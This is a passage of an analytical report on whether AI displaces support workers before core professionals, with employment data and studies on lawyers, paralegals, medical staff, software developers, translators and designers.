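The legal figures for 2021 and 2023 come from Singulariki, a website that compiles occupational data. On Felten's scale, which is not a percentage, the average occupation scores zero and the highest scores 1.53, so everybody in law is near the top. The 1.38 for all legal occupations includes support workers, so lawyers, judges and the other core roles must average more than that.

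The scores of 45 percent for paralegals and 48 percent for lawyers are too close to establish any order. With about 20 tasks in an occupation, a rater who moves one task from "needs added software" to "direct" raises the score by 2.5 points, so re-rating one or two paralegal tasks would close the gap. Frey and Osborne's very large gap is no better as evidence, because they labeled both jobs by hand. Exposure studies therefore provide no good reason to expect either order for the pair that people mention most often.

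Outside law, the support role scores higher in three of the five rows, but two of those three pairs are weak tests of the claim. Programmers and software developers both write code, so a programmer is more a colleague than an assistant. Physicians probably score low partly because they examine and treat patients in person, so their score is little evidence about desk-based professions. The third support role is the payroll clerk, whose score comes from raters who knew the job title.

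## Paralegals and lawyers: the effect of licences and liability

Paralegals and lawyers have about the same exposure scores, but the scores don't account for the licence that only lawyers hold. Because the law requires a lawyer to take responsibility for legal advice, the core job can survive even if software does most of the work. The licence protects individual lawyers' jobs much less, since one lawyer can take responsibility for as much work as they can check.

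So far, support jobs in American law have not consistently declined before lawyers' jobs. The number of legal secretaries has been falling for years, but the number of paralegals grew faster than the number of lawyers until at least 2024.

### Cheaper hands

The paralegal occupation grew as paralegals took over tasks from lawyers. The American Bar Association began to promote the idea in the late 1960s because paralegals cost less. At 2025 median pay, a firm that moves ten hours of research from a lawyer to a paralegal saves about $470, less the cost of the lawyer's time explaining and checking the work.

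Firms could also charge clients for the paralegal's time. In *Missouri v. Jenkins* (1989), the US Supreme Court ruled that when the losing side in a civil rights case has to pay the winner's legal fees, it pays for paralegals at market rates. Firms normally treat a secretary's time as overhead and cover it out of their lawyers' fees.

The 2010 figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Employment by occupation*. The later ones come from the Bureau's *Lawyers*, its page on paralegals and, for legal secretaries, O\*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*.

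| | 2010 | 2024 | 2034 (projected) | Change, 2024–34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 728,200 | 864,800 | 900,700 | +4% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 256,000 | 376,200 | 376,800 | 0% |
| Legal secretaries | Over 200,000 | 156,300 | 147,300 | −6% |
| Paralegals per 100 lawyers | 35 | 44 | 42 | |

Between 2010 and 2024, the number of paralegals rose by 47 percent and the number of lawyers by 19 percent, while the number of legal secretaries fell by more than a fifth. Judged by headcount, the claim therefore held for secretaries but not for paralegals. Employment in the two support roles combined grew by at most 17 percent, slightly less than employment of lawyers.

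Part of this may be a change of job title. The Bureau counts "legal assistants" with paralegals, so a firm that renamed its secretaries legal assistants and gave them some research to do would have moved them from a shrinking occupation to a growing one. Legal secretaries, like other secretaries, lost typing and calendar work when lawyers got their own computers, and some of them probably moved into drafting and filing.

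### Software that reads the documents

In a large lawsuit, each side has to hand over its relevant documents, which may be scattered among millions of emails. Around 2000, finding them took large teams of paralegals, first-year associates and contract lawyers (licensed lawyers hired by the hour for a single case). Firms first used keyword searches to reduce the number of documents people had to read. By about 2010 they also had predictive coding. An experienced lawyer marks a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, a program learns from the marks and ranks the rest, and reviewers read only the documents near the top. A federal judge in New York approved the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012, which made it safer for other lawyers to use.

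Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack (2011) compared software-assisted document review with people reading every document, using results from a contest in which teams searched the same collection of emails. The software-assisted teams were at least as accurate overall, and people on those teams read only 1.9 percent of the documents on average. At 50 documents an hour, reviewing a million documents this way would take 380 hours instead of 20,000.

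Most of the lost hours had been worked by low-ranking people, both support workers and licensed lawyers. Contract lawyers were probably the most vulnerable, because a firm could stop hiring them from one case to the next. So the best example of automation in law before generative AI doesn't show support roles being automated first. The software took over the easiest work, whether support workers or lawyers had been doing it, and the number of paralegals kept growing afterwards.

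In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2016), Dana Remus, a law professor, and Frank Levy, an economist who also worked on the routine-task framework of 2003, estimated how much of lawyers' own work could be automated. They took the hours spent on each kind of task from the itemised bills that law firms send to corporate clients, and judged how much of each task the software of the time could do. Document review took up only about 4 percent of lawyers' hours at large firms, because those firms had already automated it or sent it elsewhere. Adopting all existing legal software at once would have cut lawyers' hours by about 13 percent, but Remus and Levy thought 2.5 percent a year over five years was more realistic.

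A firm whose lawyers need 13 percent fewer hours for the same work must find 15 percent more work to keep them all busy. A decade of growth in demand could provide that much, and the number of lawyers did keep rising.

The study measured only lawyers' hours, so it cannot show whether paralegals would have lost a larger share. It also classed legal writing and advice as work that software did badly, which was reasonable at the time. AI now drafts contracts and briefs, so the same bills would give a much higher figure today.

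### What a licence blocks

Each American state's highest court sets the rules for becoming a lawyer. Most states require a law degree, a written exam and a character review, and qualifying usually takes seven years of study after high school. State rules forbid anyone else to practise law, which includes at least advising clients on their own cases and representing them in court. A company therefore cannot sell legal advice unless a lawyer is responsible for it, however good its software is.

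Liability also protects lawyers' work from automation. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Clients can also sue for malpractice, and the state can suspend a lawyer's licence. Because of these risks, a lawyer will want to check the AI's work, which takes hours.

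Licensing and liability rules do not protect paralegals from automation. A lawyer is equally responsible for a paralegal's mistakes and for software's, so the rules give the lawyer no reason to prefer the paralegal. If the software makes fewer mistakes, liability is a reason to switch to it. This is the best argument that support roles in law are automated before core roles, and it would hold even if AI were as good at lawyers' tasks as at paralegals'.

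The licence also keeps paralegals from taking on lawyers' work. A paralegal with a good AI system might be able to handle a simple divorce from beginning to end, but in most states doing so without a lawyer would be illegal. In 2021 Arizona began to license "legal paraprofessionals", who may advise clients and appear in court in some kinds of case, including family law. If many states did the same, paralegals could start to take work from lawyers, which is the reverse of the usual forecast.

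### What a licence doesn't block

Licensing rules require a lawyer to answer for the work, but they do not set how many lawyers a firm must employ. Suppose a firm has ten lawyers, and each contract takes one lawyer five hours. In a 40-hour week, they complete 80 contracts. If AI writes the drafts and a lawyer needs two hours to check each one, a lawyer can complete 20 contracts a week, so four lawyers can do all 80. Every contract still has a lawyer who answers for it, but the firm has to find 120 more contracts a week to keep the other six employed.

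In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law in 2025, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover debts through the courts. Under its licence, named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work, but it still planned to handle many more claims per solicitor than an ordinary firm.

Clients can also do legal work without a lawyer. People may represent themselves in court, and a company's employees can draft its contracts. Licensing rules restrict who may sell legal work to others, so they do little to protect lawyers from losing work when a client has a chatbot write a letter the client would once have paid for.

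England restricts legal work less than the United States does. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only a few activities for authorised people, such as appearing in court and conducting a lawsuit, and general legal advice is not one of them. If licences were the main thing keeping lawyers in work, English solicitors should be losing jobs sooner than American lawyers, but their number is still growing. Clients' preference for a qualified person may matter more than the licence, or software may have become good enough only recently for the difference in rules to matter.

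### How far to trust the official projections

In *Employment Projections* (2026), which covers 2025 to 2035, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects legal occupations to grow about as fast as the average for all jobs, which is 3.5 percent. Its projection for lawyers is 5 percent, according to The Professions Cloud's guide *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* (2026). If lawyers do grow faster than the group, the other legal jobs, many of them held by paralegals, will probably grow more slowly.

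The Bureau counts legal secretaries under office and administrative support rather than legal occupations, and it expects office and administrative support to shrink by 4.0 percent, a loss of 752,100 jobs. The growth figure for "legal occupations" therefore leaves out the legal job with the clearest decline.

These projections are weak evidence about AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will improve at about its historical pace, and it adjusts for AI only where it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change. It says its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress were much faster. Still, its *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) lists some legal jobs as potentially susceptible to AI.

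The Bureau of Labor Statistics also has a mixed record on paralegals. Athens Tech's *Paralegal Studies* quotes the Bureau's projection of 10 percent growth between 2019 and 2029. The number of paralegals grew by 11 percent in the first five of those years, from about 338,000 to 376,200. But later editions of the Bureau's page projected growth of only 1 percent between 2023 and 2033 and almost none between 2024 and 2034.

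The projections are more useful as evidence about turnover. Each year about 3 percent of lawyers leave the occupation, compared with about 10 percent of paralegals and 13 percent of legal secretaries. If every employer stopped hiring for two years, the number of lawyers would fall by about 6 percent and the number of paralegals by about 20 percent. Support jobs can therefore shrink about three times as fast without any dismissals, so they would decline ahead of core jobs even if AI affected both equally.

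### A 61 percent fall in advertisements

In June, The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reported that British advertisements for paralegals on the job site Adzuna had fallen 61 percent since August 2023. The figure comes from GenieAI, a legal technology company, which counted listings on Adzuna, Reed and LinkedIn. Over the past year, paralegal listings on all three sites fell about 21 percent, and legal secretary listings fell 37 percent. Meanwhile, the number of practising solicitors in England and Wales rose 3.1 percent in the year to April 2026, to a record 176,440. GenieAI attributes the difference to AI.

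A company that sells AI to lawyers has an interest in that conclusion, though the counts are probably right. The comparison is weak because job advertisements measure hiring, while the number of solicitors measures headcount. It would show support workers falling behind even if both groups were doing equally well.

The number of solicitors also reacts slowly. Solicitors need two years of work experience to qualify, so those who joined the profession in early 2026 started it in 2024 at the latest. Paralegal work has counted towards this experience since 2021, so some of the growth in solicitors is probably paralegals who qualified. A fall in paralegal hiring now would reduce the number of new solicitors in a few years.

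British employers were also advertising fewer jobs overall. A McKinsey analysis reported in Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Already Showing Signs of Slashing UK Job Openings* (2025) found 31 percent fewer online postings in spring 2025 than three years before. McKinsey linked the fall partly to slow growth and high borrowing costs, though it was sharpest in jobs exposed to AI. Adzuna's listings for graduate jobs fell 45 percent in the year to July 2026, according to The London Economic (2026), more than twice the fall for paralegals over a similar period. GenieAI's own benchmark, taken from official statistics, shows a smaller fall in total vacancies of 7.1 percent in a year. Law firms also had a separate reason to advertise less, as firms in London's financial district returned to their pre-pandemic hiring in 2023, according to City AM's *Legal sector job vacancies in the City plummeted last year*.

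The timing doesn't fit a single cause well. If the figures refer to the same listings, paralegal advertisements had halved by mid-2025 and then fell by another fifth. Advertisements for legal secretaries had fallen only about 6 percent by mid-2025 and then dropped by more than a third. A secretary's letters and forms do not seem harder to automate than a paralegal's research, which makes it less likely that AI reached the paralegals' work two years earlier.

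A 61 percent fall in hiring would cut the number of British paralegals by about 6 percent a year, if they leave at the American rate of 10 percent a year and employers replace only 39 percent of them. The drop could be much smaller, because many advertisements are meant to replace someone who has moved to another firm. In a weak market fewer people move, so there are fewer advertisements without any loss of jobs.

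*Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the American legal services industry employed 1.2452 million people in July 2026, 21,700 more than a year before. Law360's *Legal Sector Adds 2K Jobs, For 6th Straight Month Of Growth* reports that the industry was still growing in September. These totals don't separate lawyers from paralegals, but they make a large fall in paralegal jobs unlikely. About 278,000 paralegals worked in legal services in 2024. If a tenth of them had lost their jobs in the year to July, employment in the rest of the industry would have had to grow by about 5 percent to produce the total, which is about as much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects lawyer employment to grow in a decade. A fall of 1 or 2 percent could easily go unnoticed in these totals.

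### Whom the large firms cut

Some large international law firms have cut staff and given AI as a reason. Axios notes that Clifford Chance did so in 2025. The Financial Times, which first reported the cuts, put them at about 50 jobs in London. Baker McKenzie announced in early 2026 that it would cut hundreds of jobs.

Both firms made these cuts among business services staff, who work in areas such as finance, marketing, personnel and IT. They are support workers in that they are not lawyers, but they support the firm as a whole rather than a particular lawyer's cases. Few of them are paralegals. Clifford Chance was also moving work to cheaper offices abroad, so AI may not have been the main reason for its cuts.

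The way law firms charge may explain why these jobs went first. Suppose a firm bills 100 hours of document review at $300 an hour. If software cuts the work to ten hours, the bill falls from $30,000 to $3,000, and most of the saving goes to the client unless the firm can charge a fixed price. If software does the work of somebody in the accounts department, the firm keeps the whole saving. Firms therefore have good reason to automate unbilled work first, including secretaries' work, and to be slower to automate the work of paralegals and associates. That reason weakens once clients refuse to pay for hours a machine could save. The Bureau expects price competition to make firms rethink how they staff projects, and says some routine legal work may be automated or go to cheaper providers.

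### Are junior associates hit as early as paralegals?

There is a good theoretical case that first-year associates are at least as exposed to automation as paralegals. They do much of the same reading and drafting, and their licence gives them little protection because the partner who signs the work has one too. The largest American firms also pay them $225,000 a year, so hiring one fewer saves as much as cutting three and a half paralegals at median pay.

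However, firms need some junior lawyers to have partners later. Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Axios that junior work has always served both to bill clients and to train lawyers. Firms don't have this training reason to keep paralegals. But training an associate benefits the firm only if the associate stays, and many leave, so each firm would rather its competitors paid for it.

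Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 graduates from the class of 2025, 7.5 percent fewer than the year before, according to data from the National Association for Law Placement that Mehta reports. This was the first fall since the class of 2014. But the whole class was 7.0 percent smaller, so these firms hired about 18 percent of the graduates in both years. Large firms also hire mostly from their summer programmes, and they choose the students for those about two years before graduation. The class of 2025 is therefore better evidence of what firms expected in 2023 than of what AI has done since.

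Other evidence points more clearly towards juniors. In a separate survey, 141 American and Canadian firms hired 3,296 experienced associates from other firms in 2025 and 3,039 beginners. Firms would hire this way if they wanted lawyers but not beginners, though a lawyer who changes firms doesn't add to the total number employed, and one year's figures don't show whether the balance has changed. A paralegal with a graduate offer, interviewed in *Graduate law jobs are changing, not disappearing* (Robbie, 2026), said that some firms in Australia are taking fewer graduates while others are taking more because AI has helped them grow.

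AI has also created a few jobs in law, and so far many of these go to experienced lawyers. *The rise of the legal engineer* (Krajelis, 2026) describes people who turn legal work into working AI systems. In the first half of 2026, 46 lawyers left the 200 largest American firms for AI companies, 15 of them for such jobs. Jana Elmore, now lead legal engineer at the AI company Legora, was a litigation associate with a decade of experience when she was offered the job in 2025. These employers are paying for a lawyer's experience, although in principle a paralegal who knows the case files could run the AI.

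If firms do cut beginners, the number of lawyers will change slowly, because only about 3 percent leave the profession each year. A missing class of associates becomes a shortage of experienced lawyers perhaps a decade later. The number of lawyers could therefore fall long after the number of paralegals, even if AI reached the work of both in the same year.

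## Medicine, software, translation and design: where the order differs

In law, a licence protects the core role, and nearly all the support work is reading and writing. Other fields combine these features differently. Doctors need a licence too, but many of the people who support them work with their hands. Translators and graphic designers usually need no licence and seldom have assistants. Software has a formal support role, but many people in the core role also do that work.

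### Medicine: more aides, fewer typists

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects healthcare support jobs to grow by 13.3 percent between 2025 and 2035, and healthcare practitioner and technical jobs by 8.0 percent, which is the opposite of what we would expect if support roles were automated first.

The two groups do not correspond exactly to support and core roles, which weakens the comparison. By BLS's figures for individual occupations, home health and personal care aides account for three-quarters of the growth in healthcare support. These aides help old and disabled people at home, and few work alongside a doctor. The rest of the support group grows by only 7.4 percent, slightly less than the practitioners. The practitioner group also contains many support workers, such as pharmacy technicians and the medical records specialists who assign billing codes.

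Single occupations give a clearer picture:

| Occupation | Role | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | Support, hands-on | 4,677,100 | +18.1% |
| Medical assistants | Support, hands-on and clerical | 833,900 | +12.9% |
| Nursing assistants | Support, hands-on | 1,505,900 | +2.6% |
| Medical records specialists | Support, text | 200,700 | +7.8% |
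| Medical transcriptionists | Support, text | 42,000 | −4.4% |
| Registered nurses | Core | 3,465,400 | +5.6% |
| Family medicine physicians | Core | 114,300 | +3.3% |
| Nurse practitioners | Between support and core | 336,300 | +41.0% |

Jobs for medical assistants, who take patients' vital signs and schedule their appointments, grow about four times as fast as jobs for family doctors. Jobs for nursing assistants grow only half as fast as those for registered nurses, so physical work protects a job from software but doesn't guarantee growth. The Bureau expects more care to take place at home, which may be why jobs for home aides grow much faster than jobs for nursing assistants.

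An ageing population drives most of these numbers, so, like the Bureau's projections for lawyers, they are weak evidence about AI. They are still a good reason not to treat medical support jobs as one group.

Medical transcriptionists do fit the claim that support roles are automated first. A doctor dictates a report and the transcriptionist turns the recording into text. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists*, speech recognition software now usually writes the first draft, and the transcriptionist checks it against the recording and corrects it. The software also lets doctors complete the record during the visit, which leaves nothing to transcribe. Managers took over their secretaries' typing in much the same way.

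Transcriptionists held 43,900 jobs in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 42,000 in 2025. That one-year loss of 1,900 jobs equals the projected loss for the entire next decade, so the projection is probably too mild. Medical scribes, who sit in on visits and type the doctor's notes, seem at least as vulnerable, since AI tools can now listen to the conversation and draft the note. The Bureau has no separate category for scribes, so its tables would not show a fall in their number.

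Nurse practitioners are moving into medicine's core role, the doctor's. They are nurses with a graduate degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, in many states without a doctor's supervision. They have taken on a lot of doctors' work, and the number of doctors is still growing. BLS expects 137,800 more nurse practitioners by 2035, more than all the family doctors working today. It attributes the growth to team-based care, not to AI. Still, the growth shows what could happen in law if more states followed Arizona and let people without a full law licence advise clients.

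### Radiologists, ten years after the forecast

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton forecast that AI would replace radiologists within a decade, which is now over. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 28,200 radiologists in 2024 and 28,700 in 2025, and it expects 29,600 in 2035. That 3.4 percent growth from 2025 is almost the same as for family doctors, so the official forecast shows no visible disadvantage for radiologists.

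The Bureau projects that employment of radiologists will grow because it expects rising demand for healthcare to outweigh the efficiency they gain from AI. How much demand must rise depends on how much more efficient they become. If each radiologist reads 20 percent more scans in 2035 than today, the number of scans has to rise by 24 percent for employment to grow as projected, or about 2.2 percent a year. If each reads 50 percent more, it has to rise by 55 percent, or 4.5 percent a year. Growth of 2.2 percent a year is easy to believe in an ageing country, but 4.5 percent would need scans to become much cheaper or doctors to order many more of them.

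A core-first order would also be easiest to explain in radiology. There are about eight radiologic technologists, who position patients and operate the equipment, for every radiologist. If software read every scan, somebody would still have to take it, and cheaper readings would probably mean more scans and more technologists. BLS already expects the number of technologists to grow by 5.0 percent, faster than the number of radiologists, and the number of sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, to grow by 13.9 percent. So far, though, the number of radiologists has not fallen.

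### Software: a support role or a job title?

The official description of software work neatly separates support roles from core ones. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, developers work out what users need and design the program, programmers write the code, and testers look for defects and report them to the developers.

Seen this way, the recent figures back the claim that support roles are automated before core roles. After adjusting for industry, Levanon finds that employment fell for programmers, web developers and testers in 2023–25, while it grew by about 2 percent a year for software developers, about 5 percent for information security analysts and about 17 percent for data scientists.

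However, the number of programmers in the United States began falling long before AI coding tools arrived. Fortune (2025) reported that it rose from more than 300,000 in 1980 to a peak of more than 700,000 in the early 2000s, then fell to about half the peak by 2025, including a recent drop of 27.5 percent. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, put programmers at 0.29 percent of American workers in 2022, or about 450,000 people. Most of the fall from the peak therefore came before ChatGPT.

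Part of the change was in job titles. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, argue that people who call themselves software developers are mostly hands-on coders, citing workers' own descriptions of their duties. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) says that writing code is not a developer's main responsibility, though it concedes that some developers write it themselves. Crane and Soto are probably right. Fortune's figure implies about 350,000 programmers in 2025, but BLS, which relies mainly on employers' records, counts 110,800. The most likely reason for the gap is that employers list many self-described programmers as developers.

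At a growth rate of 2 percent a year, an occupation of 1.7 million developers gains roughly 34,000 jobs annually. If employers renamed 10,000 programmers as developers each year, the number of programmers would fall by 8 or 9 percent a year, but the renaming would account for less than a third of the growth in developers. Renaming could therefore explain the whole decline in programmers, though not all the growth in developers, so programmers are weak evidence that support roles are automated before core roles.

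Software testers are a better example. Their jobs fell 7 percent, from 201,700 in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine, to 187,600 in 2025. It is less convincing to explain this drop by testers being retitled as developers, because the two jobs have different duties. Developers can now have AI write the tests for their own code, so the work may be moving to the core role, as typing did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects the number of testers to grow by 5.7 percent by 2035, but a year earlier it expected 10 percent growth.

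Crane and Soto avoid the naming problem by pooling everyone whose job depends heavily on programming, about 3.7 percent of all workers, so the total stays the same when an employer renames a programmer as a developer. Coder employment had been growing by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in the raw figures it grew 3.9 percentage points more slowly afterwards. In the industries that employ the most coders, growth of about 6 percent a year stopped.

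Some of the slowdown may have happened because those industries were struggling for other reasons. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculate how many coders there would have been if coders had stayed the same share of each industry's workforce. The slowdown is still about 3 percentage points a year. Over the three and a quarter years to early 2026, that adds up to a shortfall of about 10 percent, or somewhat over half a million jobs.

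The timing of the slowdown fits AI as a cause, and the slowdown still appears when the analysis excludes the pandemic or the years 2022 and 2023. But anything else that affected coders in particular at about that time could produce the same pattern. One possibility is a tax change that took effect in 2022 and made American companies spread their deductions for software development over several years.

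Whatever caused the slowdown, developers make up so much of the pooled group that it must have included them. Testers may have lost jobs while developers kept gaining them, but growth in the core role slowed within the same few years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since lowered its forecast for developers. In July 2026 it was still publishing projected growth of 15.8 percent, or 267,700 jobs, between 2024 and 2034. Its new projection, for 2025 to 2035, is 10.2 percent, or 174,700 jobs.

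In Israel, where software is a large part of the economy, the job figures for high-tech are mixed. CTech's *Software developers face rising unemployment as Israel's tech sector evolves* reports that employment in the sector rose by 2.3 percent in 2025. Technical jobs grew by 4 percent while non-technical ones fell by 0.8 percent, which fits the pattern of support roles being affected before core roles. Yet unemployment among software developers rose to 3.5 percent. The Jerusalem Post cites research that attributes only 12 to 20 percent of the increase in developers' unemployment since 2022 to AI. According to the Taub Center, an Israeli research institute, much of AI's effect on programmers is a shift in demand from beginners to experienced people.

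### Translation: no assistant to lose first

Translators work alone, and for decades their closest thing to an assistant has been software that stores earlier translations. So when machine translation became good, it competed directly with translators themselves. Most translators also have no licence to protect them. Courts usually require certified interpreters, but anyone may do ordinary work such as translating a brochure.

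According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, translators now review text that software has produced, which the trade calls post-editing. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) compares this change with what is happening to software developers. Drawing on existing studies rather than new measurements, it predicts that freelancers will feel the change before salaried staff, because they seldom have an employer to train them for other work. If checking a page takes a third as long as translating it, one post-editor can do the work of three translators. The remaining job also looks more like a support role, in which a person corrects drafts for a process that somebody else runs.

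The official counts are consistent with freelancers losing work before employees. In 2023 the United States had 78,300 interpreters and translators, of whom 32 percent were self-employed, according to Slator, a news site for the language industry. In 2025 it had 73,900, of whom 28 percent were self-employed. Almost the entire decline seems to have been among the self-employed, whose number fell from about 25,100 to 20,700, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,200. This split is approximate because the percentages are rounded.

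Payroll surveys do not cover freelancers. Levanon worries that they therefore exaggerate losses, because a designer who leaves a company to freelance looks like a lost job. For translators, the surveys seem to understate losses, and a simple payroll count would have shown hardly any. Levanon does find a decline among employed translators, but measures it relative to other jobs, so a flat count would appear as a decline if other jobs were growing.

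Evidence from online platforms, where clients hire freelancers by the project, supports the same conclusion. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a study of Google Translate's effect on translators on one such platform. The translators' earnings fell although their prices hardly changed, so they must have lost work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a review of later research on generative AI, reports that demand for writing and translation dropped substantially, with the sharpest falls in short-term jobs.

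The Bureau nevertheless projects growth of 2 percent by 2035. It counts translators together with interpreters, who work with speech, often in hospitals or courtrooms, and it expects much of the growth to come from sign language and military interpreting. It also says that computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases, which is probably out of date. Written translation could shrink considerably while total employment barely changed.

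### Design: the support layer had already gone

Graphic design jobs declined at about the same time. Levanon finds that art and design occupations grew by 2.8 percent a year in 2015–19 and shrank by 2.7 percent a year in 2023–25. The official count of graphic designers fell from 265,900 in 2024 to 253,100 in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now expects a further decline of 1.7 percent by 2035. A year earlier, BLS had expected growth of 2.1 percent because it thought AI would speed up first drafts and limit demand for designers without reducing it.

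Graphic designers decide what a page or logo should look like, and many work for clients with no art director above them. Classing them as support for art directors, whose number BLS expects to grow by 4.2 percent, would make design fit the claim that support roles are automated first. But if a role counts as support whenever somebody more senior exists, junior partners are support staff for senior partners, and the claim can never be proved wrong.

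Design once had support workers, the typesetters, whose work designers took over with desktop publishing software. The remaining support jobs are few and still declining, with 4,600 desktop publishers and 24,700 workers who prepare files for printing. Designers then prospered for decades before their own numbers fell. Of the fields considered here, design comes closest to the lag version of the claim, in which core jobs decline after support jobs do. But the lag was about thirty years or more, and a different technology caused the second decline, so the loss of typesetting jobs would not have given designers a useful warning.

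The best evidence that AI caused the recent losses comes from freelancing. A study of Upwork, a large freelance platform, described by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, compared freelancers in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT and image generators with those in less exposed ones, before and after the tools appeared. Employment and earnings fell in the exposed group. Highly rated freelancers also lost work, though not always by a statistically significant amount, so high ratings did not reliably protect them. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* also reports a 17 percent drop in postings for image work.

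*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, who don't appear in American statistics even when their clients are American. Twenty-one used generative AI, and sixteen, including thirteen of the users, thought it was replacing human work. Mostafizur Rahman, a designer and video editor, said that a logo which used to take three to five days now takes AI at most 15 minutes. If he meant eight-hour days, a designer who made only logos would need at least 96 times as many orders to stay equally busy. Some of those days must have been spent waiting for clients to reply, but even a tenfold increase in demand for logos is hard to imagine. Thirty interviews cannot show how many jobs have been lost, but they do explain why designers might not get more work by working faster.

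### What the work consists of

Some of these occupations have official counts for both 2024 and 2025:

| Occupation | Role | Jobs in 2024 | Jobs in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical transcriptionists | Support | 43,900 | 42,000 | −4% |
| Software testers | Support | 201,700 | 187,600 | −7% |
| Medical records specialists | Support | 194,800 | 200,700 | +3% |
| Graphic designers | Core | 265,900 | 253,100 | −5% |
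| Interpreters and translators | Core | 75,300 | 73,900 | −2% |
| Radiologists | Core | 28,200 | 28,700 | +2% |
| Software developers | Core | 1.69 million | 1.72 million | +1% |

One-year changes in these counts are rough. The same two sets of figures show almost 8 percent more paralegals and 15 percent more medical secretaries, which more likely reflects how the Bureau makes its estimates than a hiring boom. The declines for designers and translators are more credible because they match the findings of the freelance studies.

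Two of the three support roles in the table shrank, and so did two of the four core roles, so rank is a poor guide to which jobs shrink. A better rule is that a job comes under pressure early if its product is a digital file whose mistakes are easy to find or do little harm. A doctor can read through a transcript of their own dictation, and a client can look at a logo and dislike it. Most clients cannot check a translation into a language they don't read, but an awkward sentence in a hotel brochure does little harm. By contrast, a missed tumour is hard to detect and does serious harm, and medical assistants and home aides mostly don't produce files.

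Software developers only partly fit this pattern. Their code is a file, and tests find many of its mistakes, but they also decide what to build. Growth in the number of developers slowed sharply, but the number did not fall, roughly as expected for a job that mixes the two kinds of work.

The rule comes from these occupations, so fitting them is a weak test of it. It is close to the idea of codifiable work, with the consequences of mistakes added, and has the same weakness: people can adjust it after the fact.

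Medical records specialists are the hardest case for the claim that support roles are automated first. Many of them are coders, who read a doctor's notes and choose codes for each diagnosis and treatment from a published list. Few office jobs seem easier to specify, and this one is near the top of Anthropic's measure of actual AI use. Yet the number of medical records specialists rose in 2025, and BLS projects growth of 7.8 percent by 2035, while the number of transcriptionists is falling.

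The Bureau's explanation is that AI makes medical coding more efficient, but an ageing population produces more treatments to code. This is a better explanation than the cost of coding mistakes, which can lead an insurer to refuse a claim or accuse a hospital of fraud. Mistakes in transcripts can harm patients, and that risk did not protect transcriptionists' jobs. If output per worker rose by 20 percent over the decade, the amount of coding would have to grow by 29 percent to produce the projected employment. That could happen, particularly if hospitals used the time saved to record treatments more thoroughly and bill for more of them.

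In that case, the rule would correctly predict which tasks are automated but not which jobs are lost, at least while demand kept growing. If AI does most of the medical coding at large hospitals by 2030 and the number of medical records specialists is still rising, the rule will have failed for them, and growth in demand will have mattered more than the kind of work they do.

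## Employment and AI use since 2022: clerks, junior professionals and experienced professionals

In medical coding, workers use AI heavily and the number of jobs is still rising. An occupation whose workers hardly use AI can still lose jobs if other people use AI to do its work. Figures on who uses AI are therefore a poor guide to who will lose a job.

Since 2022, clerical jobs and jobs for people in their early twenties have done badly in the United States, while experienced professionals have done well. It is less clear whether clerks or young workers suffered first, and how much AI had to do with it.

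### Who uses AI at work

In August 2026 the consulting firm PwC found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at least a few times a year and 32 percent used it often, according to *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). A year earlier, 46 percent of American adults in a survey cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) were using language models at work. The surveys asked different questions, so comparing them is a poor way to measure growth.

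Better-paid office workers use AI more than most other workers. In a 2024 survey of American workers by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, more than 40 percent of those in management, business and computer occupations used generative AI at work, compared with about 20 percent of blue-collar workers. The rates are out of date, but the ranking probably still holds. Clerks seem to fall between these two groups, since Steele and Cruz found that people rarely used Claude or ChatGPT for routine office tasks. Surveys seldom compare lawyers with paralegals, so the gap within a profession is partly a guess.

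Support staff can lose work to AI even if professionals use it more than they do. Suppose ten lawyers share five full-time paralegals, and each lawyer starts using AI for research that used to take a paralegal four hours a week. The paralegals lose 40 hours of work a week, a fifth of their total, but a survey would show that all the lawyers use AI and none of the paralegals do. Managers took over their secretaries' typing in the same way.

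Customers can also use the AI directly. Levanon points to chatbots and self-service portals that answer customers before they reach an employee. Customer service representatives don't use these tools, so their job looks untouched by AI in a survey of workers. Such surveys also leave out people whose jobs no longer exist.

Some of the lost support work may never have been in-house. A 2025 MIT report, described in Axios' *AI is already displacing these jobs*, found that companies were mostly using AI to cancel contracts with outside agencies and outsourcing firms, not to dismiss their own staff. The companies studied cut outsourcing costs by $2 million to $10 million. If an American insurer cancels a contract with a claims-processing company in Manila, support jobs disappear without changing the insurer's headcount or American job figures. American data could therefore understate how early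 support workers lose work. The MIT report is weak evidence of the size of this effect, and its most striking case, a company that saved $8 million a year with an $8,000 tool, cannot be typical.

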